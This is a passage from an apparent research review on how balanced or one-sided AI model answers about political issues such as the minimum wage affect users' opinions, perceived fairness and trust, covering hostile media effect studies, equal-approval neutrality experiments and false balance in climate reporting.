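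Surprisingly, a third of the students changed their stance after talking to the reinforcing chatbot, which agreed with everything they said. Song and colleagues counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, and some students may just have been less sure when asked again. The study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't say whether the balanced chatbot changed anyone's mind. The students' distrust may also have had a cause that an ordinary assistant could avoid. The opposing chatbot had instructions to always disagree, so it switched sides when a student did, and two students found it less reliable for that reason.

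Song and colleagues chose a topic on which few students had strong feelings, and they warn that the results may not apply to subjects tied to political or religious identity.

### Understanding the other side

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether a chatbot can change how people see their opponents. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) studied 527 Americans. Some argued for their own view on a political issue, such as postal voting, while a chatbot argued against it. Others had to argue against their own view. Small comparison groups, 58 people in all, wrote an essay alone.

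After talking to a chatbot, the gap between people's feelings towards the two sides narrowed by 0.21 SD more if they had argued for their own view than if they had played devil's advocate. Those who argued for their own view also moved 0.20 SD further towards the other side's position. These figures compare two ways of talking to a chatbot, so they don't measure the effect of talking to one. Compared with writing an essay for their own view, arguing for it with the chatbot moved people's positions by 0.43 SD more and made them better at seeing the other side's perspective at that moment. Their feelings also improved by 0.33 SD more, but this difference just missed statistical significance. Support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay group.

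This is somewhat encouraging for users who argue with an assistant and get a civil counterargument. Classroom research had suggested that playing devil's advocate works better, but with a chatbot it worked worse at first. However, in an exploratory analysis, the participants who played devil's advocate became somewhat better at taking other perspectives over the next two weeks.

A chatbot can also speak as a member of the other party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o, which played a typical member of the opposing party, how that party thinks about environmental policy. Afterwards, their estimates of the other party's views were more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale (0.46 SD), and their warmth towards its members had risen by 4.3 points out of 100. Democrats had started with larger misperceptions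 and gained more. These figures compare the same people before and after, so part of the change may come from answering the same questions twice. The method also depends on how well the model portrays the party, since a caricature would give people a false picture of their opponents.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's party and its opinion separately. Each of 1,983 American adults chose an issue, stated a position and talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed. The researchers compared each version with a chatbot from the person's own party that agreed with them, since most political talk is between people who share a party and agree. Before the conversation, people felt 47.5 points warmer on average towards their own party than towards the other.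 A chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mainly by making them warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making them cooler towards their own party.

The second result counts as less polarisation, although it didn't make anyone like their opponents more. People's positions on the issue didn't shift in any version. They found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying. Almost all the effects had gone a month later.

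An assistant can use this without pretending to be a Republican. When it sets out the case for a higher minimum wage, it can mention that some Republican voters support one, if polling shows they do, and that some Democrats worry about small employers. Whether a sentence like that works as well as a conversation is unknown.

### What balanced answers have been shown to change

"Changing opinions" covers at least five outcomes. An assistant could aim for some of them and try to avoid others.

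| Outcome | Example for the minimum wage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learns that the federal minimum is $7.25 | Research with a chatbot helps about as much as web search (Luettgau and colleagues), but the trials did not isolate balanced answers |
| Certainty | Still favours $15 but is less sure | Little, because most scales mix certainty with position |
| Extremity | Goes from strong to mild support | Reading both sides mostly didn't push people apart (Guess and Coppock) |
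| Understanding of opponents | Can explain why a café owner objects | Better after talking to a chatbot that argued or spoke for the other side (Zhu and colleagues; *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*) |
| Change of position | Goes from support to opposition | 31% after a balanced chatbot, with no group that had no chatbot (Song and colleagues) |

None of these chatbot experiments compared a balanced answer with no answer, so we don't yet know whether balanced chatbot answers affect any of the five. The evidence from texts and videos is better, and it mainly suggests that giving people both sides doesn't usually push their opinions further apart. The most promising results on understanding opponents come from experiments in which the chatbot took a side. A balanced answer also contains the opponents' case, but the reader can skim it, whereas people in those experiments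 had to respond to it.

### Should a good answer leave opinions where they were?

A company that wants its assistant to be neutral might test whether users' average opinion changes after an answer. This simple test catches an assistant that pushes everyone to the left or everyone to the right, but it can miss polarisation. In the experiment by Lord and colleagues that made people worry about polarisation, the two camps of students reported moving about equally far in opposite directions, so the average change was close to zero. The average would also stay the same if nobody read the answer.

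A good answer can also fail the test. Someone who opposes a $15 federal minimum wage because they think it is already $14 has a reason to reconsider when they learn that it is $7.25. If many users share that mistake, a fair answer will move the average opinion. Luettgau and colleagues also found a shift in political views after ordinary web search, and few people would see that as a reason for voters to stop searching.

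Even so, not every shift is harmless. The people in Guess and Coppock's experiment who watched both sides wanted a minimum wage about 50 cents higher than the placebo group did, and it matters whether they had learned something or had picked up a number from a video. A developer who finds a consistent shift could look for its cause by changing one part of the answer at a time. If opinions shift less when the answer leaves out an example figure or puts the other side first, the presentation caused part of the shift. If the shift persists after those changes and appears mainly among users who had a relevant fact wrong, it is probably learning. An answer can also fail without shifting opinions, if its readers still can't explain why anyone would disagree with them.

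## Do users see a balanced answer as fair, and do they trust it?

Even if an assistant's answer about the minimum wage is fair, someone who decides after two sentences that the assistant is on the other side has little reason to keep reading or to ask another question. Perceived balance is how fair to both sides readers judge an answer to be. Research on television news gave an early reason to expect this judgment to differ greatly from how balanced the text is.

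### Both camps see bias against themselves

The students in the death penalty experiment found support for their own views in mixed evidence. Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who had worked on the experiment, noticed an apparent exception to this pattern. People with strong views often complain that a news report favours the other side, even when less committed viewers find it fair.

To study this, they and Robert Vallone showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of network news about the massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps in September 1982, soon after Israeli troops had moved into West Beirut. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, published the results in 1985. All the students saw the same programmes:

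| | Pro-Israeli students (68) | Neutral or mixed students (49) | Pro-Arab students (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel judged favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel judged unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to become more negative about Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

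Each camp thought the programmes favoured the other. People with strong views on an issue tend to see even-handed coverage of it as biased against their side, which researchers now call the hostile media effect.

Vallone and colleagues found evidence of two causes. People apply different standards, so someone who thinks nearly all the evidence supports one side will think a report that treats both sides equally has left out most of the truth. They also notice or remember different things (second and third rows). When the researchers adjusted for what students thought the programmes contained, the camps still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair, so both causes seem to matter. This resolves the puzzle, because biased assimilation also makes people think the full truth is on their side.

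On both sides, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias in the programmes, perhaps because they could think of more facts that the programmes left out. So an assistant can't assume that well-informed users will be the easiest to satisfy.

The experiment doesn't show which camp was right, if either was, because nobody independently measured the fairness of the programmes. The effect also depends on people caring about the issue. Shortly before the 1980 US presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had been fair. Among those who saw a bias, 89% said it was against their own candidate. But when the researchers tested specific articles after the election, participants showed no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few of them had strong feelings about either candidate. Other researchers have since found the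 effect in scores of surveys and experiments.

If this effect carries over fully to assistants, a balanced answer about abortion will strike both camps as biased, and a stronger paragraph for one camp will annoy the other. But the effect may be weaker, for two reasons. A reader can look back at a short written answer and see that each side got a paragraph, which is harder with half an hour of television. The students also inferred that the programmes' editors disagreed with them. An assistant has no editor choosing each story, though users may have opinions about its maker's politics.

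### How users rate default answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University, used readers' judgements to measure the slant of AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them, and judge their partisan slant.

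Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models had the second strongest, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output. People's average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking may no longer hold.

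The hostile media effect can't explain this result by itself, because it predicts that Democrats would see a slant towards Republicans, and they saw one towards their own party. Readers were therefore probably reacting to something in the text. The effect may explain why Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. If suspicion shifts Democrats' and Republicans' ratings by the same amount in opposite directions, the shifts cancel out in the average. Nobody has shown that they are equal, so the average could be wrong by an unknown amount.

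In one answer, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba said that the US should abolish the death penalty because human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder. Readers saw the answer as left-leaning. Every sentence in such an answer could be defensible, but a supporter of the death penalty would find none of their reasons in it.

The researchers then asked models for a neutral stance. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that this instruction significantly reduced the perceived left-leaning slant, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. People also said they were more likely to trust the neutral answers, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models again.

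It is less clear why the instruction worked. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides, which is a change of substance. But neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex" and "careful", which might make an answer seem fair even if it explains the other side no better. Researchers could test the effect of wording alone by adding cautious words to a one-sided answer and checking whether its ratings improve.

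Hall doesn't think assistants should always aim for neutrality. He told Harrison that it is "not a panacea", because some facts and principles may matter more than whether an answer seems slanted. A neutral tone can also favour the status quo. If an assistant calls every proposed reform complex and says nothing more, people who want change may reasonably feel that the answer is biased against them.

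### Maximum equal approval

An assistant that refuses to discuss the minimum wage shows no slant, but its answer is useless to both sides. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a stricter standard. An assistant should give an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, based this on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which tells editors to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute can accept as accurate accounts of their views.

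Maximum equal approval is the most evenly approved answer among those that cannot gain approval on one side without losing it on the other. To write this as a formula, let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the approval that answer *y* gets from each side. One answer beats another if it gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. Let *P* be the set of answers that no other answer beats, which economists call the Pareto frontier. The chosen answer is then

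*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, for *y* in *P*

"Arg min" means the answer with the smallest gap. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 with both sides and another scores 0.7 with both. Both gaps are zero, but the second answer scores higher with both sides, so only the second can be in *P*.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a large experiment. The researchers chose 20 issues on which American opinion is divided and values matter, including abortion, gun control and a $15 federal minimum wage. For each issue they collected ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly for or against a policy. Nearly all were adapted from Reddit posts. One of the minimum wage questions was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

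They then generated eight answers to each of the 200 questions, for a total of 1,600:

- Five were default answers, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick.
- Two were one-sided answers by GPT-5.4, one for each side. The instructions told the model to state the side's arguments as facts.
- One was a balanced answer, which GPT-5.4 produced by shortening the two one-sided answers. It gave each side a paragraph of the same length, between a brief opening and a closing on the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

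The researchers aimed for about 150 words per answer and removed bold type and headings, so that people would judge the content.

Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer about each. For each answer, they said how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The researchers converted the replies to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", and published the 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

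The researchers classified a person's side on the minimum wage by their view of that issue, not by their party. This matters because a majority of participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. The researchers used the liberal and conservative labels only to combine results across issues.

### Why even approval is not enough

Three of the average scores show how the definition works:

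| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced GPT | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Default GPT | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Default Grok | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The definition first removes Grok's default answer, because both sides approve of the balanced answer more, by 0.08 each. Comparing gaps alone would have left these two answers tied. GPT's default answer remains because the liberal side prefers it to the balanced answer. The last step selects the remaining answer with the smaller gap, which is the balanced one, at 0.01 against 0.12.

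These averages are only an illustration, because the researchers apply the definition to each issue separately. Averages across issues can hide a lean. Grok's default answers got more approval from the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income, and more from the conservative side on deportation and taxes on the wealthy. These differences nearly cancelled out over all 20 issues, but a user who asked only about abortion would have seen only the liberal lean.

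The balanced answer achieved maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Gemini's and GPT's default answers each did so on three, and Claude's did so on two. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the constitution should protect hate speech, but high approval from both sides was harder to get on abortion and healthcare.

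The winner on any one issue is uncertain. The 29,736 sets of ratings were spread over 20 issues and eight kinds of answer, so each kind got about 186 sets per issue, or around 93 per side if the sides were equal in size. With so few ratings, small gaps could easily be due to chance. The averages over all issues are much more reliable, and they show that all the default answers except Grok's pleased the liberal side more than the conservative side. GPT's had the largest gap and Claude's the smallest of the four.

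GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, using a procedure that forced it to give each side equal space. Ordinary default answers don't go through such a procedure. The results therefore don't show how well other models would do, or what would happen if a developer simply told an assistant to be balanced.

### What balance costs

People prefer an answer that agrees with them. One-sided answers had approval scores of about 0.75 among readers on the side they supported and below 0.50 among readers on the other. Among both liberals and conservatives, balanced answers scored 0.06 (about 8%) lower than answers that took the reader's side. A company might accept this slightly lower approval because balanced answers keep the approval of users on both sides.

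Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues argue that the balanced answers weren't biased, since each side had a paragraph, and that people disliked seeing the other side included at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers with the comment "There is no place for school vouchers, period." The researchers' explanation is plausible, but opponents of abortion may also have thought that a paragraph of 40 or 50 words was a poor statement of their case.

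Agreement that an answer was fair fell by 2% or less, on average, when people read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. Readers who would have liked more agreement still thought the balanced answers were fair. But these ratings are a weak test of balance, because people judged an answer that gave only their own side's case to be about as fair as one that gave both. A developer who asks users whether an answer was fair, but not where they stand on the issue, could take high ratings as proof of balance when most users simply agree with the assistant.

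The balanced answers fared much better than the hostile media effect would suggest. People gave a very low average rating to 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. This may be because they cared less about the issues than the people in Vallone and colleagues' study, who included students recruited from pro-Israeli and pro-Arab associations and shown coverage of a massacre a few weeks after it happened. Stray and colleagues' participants were ordinary online survey takers, and many of them probably had no strong feelings about carbon taxes or the electoral college. The large loss on abortion fits this explanation.

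Answers to charged questions also got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was especially clear for default answers. A charged question often contains a claim. The minimum wage question, for example, implies that an increase benefits nobody. The assistant has to challenge the claim, accept it or ignore it, and each choice can annoy someone. The participants rated answers to other people's questions, so they may have been calmer than someone who had just typed an angry question and wanted agreement.

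### What people liked and disliked

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and the researchers used a model to sort the comments. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 66% mentioned its balanced presentation and 40% its impartiality, even where they disagreed with it. For default answers, the shares were 29% and 19%. Balanced answers got less praise for being clear and concise (72%, compared with 82%) and for supporting claims with evidence (3%, compared with 10%). The difference in evidence may come from the format, because a 150-word answer with an opening, two arguments and a closing has little room for figures.

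Some people who disliked the balanced answers seem to show the hostile media effect. In 45% of their comments, they complained that the answer was one-sided, even though it contained a paragraph for each side. They also called the answer oversimplified (45%), hard to follow (20%) or falsely balanced (10%), with some comments counted in more than one category. Participants also criticised some answers for applying cost-benefit reasoning to moral questions, which they found dehumanising. An assistant that compares the two sides of the abortion debate by their economic effects could therefore seem unfair to both.

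People can approve of an answer that changes their opinion. One person who liked Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage wrote, "It can hurt people as well." The comment suggests that some readers welcome an argument they had not considered, provided the answer doesn't treat them as foolish for missing it.

### Does approval measure fairness?

Stray originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represented their view alongside others. The main results of the later experiment instead use a broader statement, "I approve of this AI response". Someone might approve of an answer because it is polite, short or flattering.

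Stray and colleagues defend this choice with evidence from their own survey. Participants' approval of an answer was strongly related to how fair they rated it, how well they thought it summarised the issue and whether they thought it included their view. All of these measures gave similar results about which answers did best. Earlier research had likewise found that readers who call a newspaper fair also tend to call it accurate, complete and honest. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure a single underlying judgement.

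But people who like an answer may also agree with all the statements without thinking much about how the statements differ. A strong correlation can't distinguish that from a careful judgement of fairness. Moving from a friendly answer to a balanced one lowered perceived fairness a little and approval more, which suggests that people do separate the two to some degree.

The researchers also compare an assistant to a mediator, who needs both parties' trust, and think that one source trusted by everyone is better than separate sources for hostile groups. They reject the idea that a neutral assistant must leave users' opinions unchanged, because it would then have to hide the facts most likely to change someone's mind.

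They expect each side to act as a check on the other. Supporters of a $15 minimum wage will mark an answer down if it makes their case badly, and opponents will mark it down if it makes that case with misleading claims. An answer that both sides rate well should therefore contain the strongest arguments for each side that the other accepts as fair. This could work well when people know the subject, but supporters who don't know the best argument for their own position can't notice that it is missing.

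Equal approval also gives a small camp as much influence as a large one. Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal groups alike preserves existing power. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities often have less power and would gain from equal weight, and that people usually disagree about which side is the powerful one. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better. Under their method, someone must also decide which positions count as sides. This is harder for an assistant that has to answer any question than for a survey with 20 prepared issues.

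### Do people trust balanced answers?

People who approved of an answer were also more likely to say that they trusted the AI that wrote it and would use it again, although they agreed less readily with these two statements. Smaller experiments on trust had similar results.

In one study, liberal and conservative Americans trusted moderate answers from a chatbot about as much as answers from their own side. The 66 participants read screenshots of answers on subjects including abortion, immigration and gun laws, written by versions of ChatGPT that researchers had told to respond as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the competence of the independent version about 0.56 points more than that of the version that challenged their politics, and they trusted the version that matched their politics 0.55 points more. The pattern was similar for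 trust in the chatbot's morality, with differences of 0.85 points for the independent version and 0.97 points for the matching one.

The citations had no significant effect on either kind of trust, even when an answer challenged people's beliefs. Perhaps a source doesn't help if the reader distrusts it, or people pay little attention to sources they can't click on in a screenshot. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Citations still let a careful user check a claim, so this result isn't a reason to leave them out.

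A moderate answer isn't necessarily balanced, because an independent can argue firmly for a middle position. Song and colleagues did test a balanced chatbot. Students trusted it more than the opposing one, but their ratings of the conversation's quality did not differ reliably between the chatbots.

### When people hear that a model is biased

An assistant's reputation can affect users' trust before they read its answer. In the United States, politicians and business leaders have accused popular models of political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effects of such accusations in a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

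Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers told the model to persuade them of the economists' view and not to invent evidence. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

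| Screen before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 |
| AI systems may be biased in general | Not clearly different from no information |
| The model's training data favour the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration fund, and Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign. Both statements were true, so the researchers could make the same model look hostile to either party without lying.

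People who saw this message wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed the model. Afterwards they were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 SD) and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general (by 0.10 SD). The message reduced persuasion, with no significant difference in the size of the reduction between Democrats and Republicans.

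The general notice about bias had no clear effect, unlike Orchinik and Rand's general warning. One likely reason is that their warning mentioned manipulation, while this notice described AI systems as helpful tools whose developers try to make them balanced. Readers had no reason to think the bias would be against them.

The experiment also suggests that suspicion can make people resist accurate information, a question the studies of warnings left open. The model was instructed to be truthful and argued for the economists' consensus, but suspicion still made it less convincing. However, some of the six beliefs involve values as well as facts, such as the belief that the government should balance its budget as a household does, so people who kept that belief weren't necessarily making a mistake.

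It is unclear how far this applies to a balanced answer, because the chatbot was arguing for one position. A balanced answer isn't meant to change anyone's mind, so users may have less to resist. But users who expect a hostile assistant might read its paragraph for the other side as sincere and the paragraph for their own side as a token gesture. Researchers could test this by showing users the same balanced answer with and without a message about the model's politics.

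### Can rewording win over the other side?

Hostile wording is also an obstacle, and a developer can change it much more easily than a hostile reputation. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested two ways of changing the wording of opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel.

In the first experiment, 176 Republicans each read ten headlines, some in their original form and some after OpenAI's o3-mini had replaced emotional words with milder ones. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism", and "a license to discriminate" became "a permission to discriminate". The changes made no significant difference to whether readers trusted a headline, thought it told the whole story or were open to its perspective. The estimated gain in trust was 0.05 points on a seven-point scale.

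In the second experiment, the model could restructure the sentences and use a more conservative style of communication. The example headline, which had originally stated that Trump's order permitted discrimination, now stated that people viewed it that way. The rewriting made conservatives trust the headlines more, find them more complete and feel more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the changes.

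An assistant makes a similar choice when it writes "a $15 minimum wage destroys jobs" or "opponents expect a $15 minimum wage to destroy jobs". The second version shows readers whose claim it is, and replacing "destroys" with "reduces" in the first would not do that. But attributing a well-established claim to one side makes it look more doubtful than it is. The headlines were also opinion pieces by a known partisan outlet, so readers had a reason for suspicion that they might not have with an assistant.

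In a check on the first experiment, another 100 conservatives saw the original and softened headlines side by side and rated the softened ones as slightly less biased, at 59.4 compared with 63.1 out of 100. People who read only one version of each headline didn't respond to the difference. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants also compared answers in pairs, so they may have noticed slants that a user who sees only one answer would miss, though a missed slant can still affect what that user learns.

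Feroz and Kunst also asked six models to imitate the participants. All six predicted that milder words would work, which was wrong, and three predicted a liberal backlash against the rewritten headlines that never came. Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated participants to test new answers cheaply, but only after checking them against real ratings, and this result shows why the check is necessary. (Automated scores of the text itself raise separate problems.)

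### Is more trust good if the answer is wrong?

Trusting an answer helps users when the information is correct, but it can also lead them to accept errors. Suppose a balanced answer says that a $15 minimum wage would give 5 million workers a raise, when the right figure is several times higher. A user who trusts the answer because it treats both sides politely is less likely to check the figure. A blatantly partisan answer with the same error might do less damage, because its tone would make some readers suspicious.

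Stray and colleagues hypothesise that maximum equal approval will favour accurate answers, because the side that an error hurts will object to it, but they leave this for future research to test. The hypothesis is most plausible for errors that clearly favour one side and that the other side can recognise. Equal approval offers little protection against a wrong date, a pair of invented studies that support one side each, or a mistaken belief that both sides share. As the next section describes, even conspiracy believers can trust a chatbot, but their trust doesn't show that its answers are right.

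A developer could test whether balance makes errors more believable. One group of users would read a balanced answer with correct figures, and a second would read the same answer with one incorrect figure. Two more groups would read a one-sided answer, one with the correct figure and the other with the incorrect one. As in the research on inoculation, the developer would check whether balance makes people better at telling the correct figure from the wrong one, or just more likely to believe both.

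## When does presenting both sides mislead?

An answer can mislead users even if every statement in it is accurate. Suppose someone asks whether human activity is causing climate change, and the assistant gives one paragraph to the scientists who think so and an equal one to those who don't. The user will think scientists are split. Giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one is called false balance. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* defines the term more broadly, to include unequal treatment that makes two sides look closer than the evidence justifies. By that definition, an answer that gives sceptics a third of the space could still be false balance.

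### Climate change in the newspapers

The best-known evidence comes from American newspapers. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 news stories about global warming from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories that dealt with the human contribution, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human role. The Boykoffs thought these stories came closest to the science, so they weren't asking reporters to leave sceptics out.

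In 1988 and 1989, most stories stressed the human role in climate change. Equal treatment of both sides became common in 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. An industry plan leaked in 1998 proposed recruiting and training more sceptics, and measuring success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If reporters give equal space to any opposing voice, an interest group can gain that space by supplying one.

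The Boykoffs also looked at 367 stories about what to do about global warming and found that 78% gave balanced accounts of the options, from voluntary measures to mandatory cuts. They counted this as bias too, because they thought scientists generally agreed that mandatory action was needed immediately. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that the coverage of the science had serious problems but objects that the paper confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is sound, so the 78% mostly isn't evidence of false balance, though the 53% is. Scientists can estimate how much the seas will rise under each policy, but they have no special authority over who should pay to prevent it.

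Counting stories can't show what readers concluded from them. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cites surveys in which most Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate, despite years of balanced coverage.

### What conflicting comments do to readers

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) ran a demanding test of the effect on readers. Each of 393 Americans saw one of four statements and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain.

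| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

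Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. On the first two statements, people who read the comments thought the economists agreed less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy, even though everyone had the percentages. The comments made little difference on the other two statements, where the economists were divided. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no clear difference.

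The dissenting comments on the first two statements weren't strong. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax called both approaches ineffective but didn't dispute that the tax is cheaper. The one who disagreed about taxi prices thought the policy was probably good but some people would lose.

In three similar experiments, people estimated films' overall scores from the numbers of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews were worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made sure they read it. Even then, their average estimate for the good films was lower by only about 5 points out of 100.

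Koehler suggests several possible reasons. People may forget that the dissenter was chosen for disagreeing, they may assume that two opposing comments represent two equal camps, or the conflict may make them less sure of everything. An assistant that writes "93% of economists agree, but one critic warns" could have the same effect.

### Can stating the weight of evidence repair the damage?

Some news organisations, including the BBC, try to avoid false balance by telling audiences where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested this approach with 714 Americans, using a mock news article that presented the views of mainstream climate scientists, followed by those of scientists who rejected human-caused warming. Participants then estimated the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are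 causing global warming, which is about 97%.

| What people read | Average estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| Neither the article nor any other information | 68.9% |
| The article only | 63.5% |
| Evidence of 97% agreement, then the article | 86.1% |
| An explanation of false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| Both, then the article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered estimates by about 5 points (0.24 SD), which was barely statistically significant. It had no significant effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming or supported climate policies. Evidence of the agreement raised estimates by more than the article lowered them.

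Koehler's results don't necessarily conflict with this, because the two studies made different comparisons. Koehler gave everyone the numbers and found that the comments still did some harm. Cook and colleagues gave only some people the 97% figure and found that it did much more good than the article did harm. No group read the figure without the article, so we don't know whether the article also lowered the estimates of people who were given the figure.

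In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that contrarian views reduced people's sense of expert agreement even alongside a mainstream view, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, people gave the contrarians less weight after reading a statement about the broader consensus. Such a statement may also work if it comes last.

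Giving the better-supported side more speakers seems to help less than rebutting the other side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 participants, mostly German students, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The opponent did about the same damage to people's willingness to get vaccinated whether the panel had three guests on each side or five advocates of vaccination and one opponent. A rebuttal reduced the damage. A short warning about false balance before the debate also reduced it, but the effect was small and the warning didn't reliably protect general attitudes to the vaccine.

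None of these studies used a chatbot. But their results apply more directly to assistants than the research on persuasion does, because most of them concern whether people understand what experts think, and conveying that is also a goal for an informative assistant. The results suggest that an assistant should state explicitly how strongly experts agree, because users may not infer it from the number of sentences each side gets. If the assistant mentions a dissenting view, it should also explain why most experts reject it. This makes that part of the answer refutational, which is appropriate when the evidence is lopsided.

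### A chatbot that shows both

Equal treatment can win over people who distrust mainstream sources. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built Infobot, a simple chatbot that offered eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four led to mainstream articles and four to articles that opposed climate action, two of which alleged a secret plot. Users chose at least four headlines and read summaries of the articles.

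The researchers expected people with strong conspiracy beliefs to trust Infobot less than other people did. They trusted it more:

| Study | Participants with strong conspiracy beliefs | Their trust (1–7) | Participants with weak conspiracy beliefs | Their trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs in general | 84 | 5.48 | 93 | 4.39 |
| Conspiracy beliefs about climate change | 23 | 5.54 | 35 | 4.54 |

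The second study was needed because the two groups in the first were about equally likely to accept that humans are causing global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged either group. It was also very small.

Neither study included a chatbot that showed only mainstream articles, so we can't tell whether people trusted Infobot for its balance or would have trusted any convenient news tool. The researchers didn't compare people's climate beliefs before and after they used Infobot, so the studies can't show whether using it changed those beliefs. In the first study, people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time than other participants on three of the four mainstream articles. They may have liked seeing their own view included without learning much about the other one.

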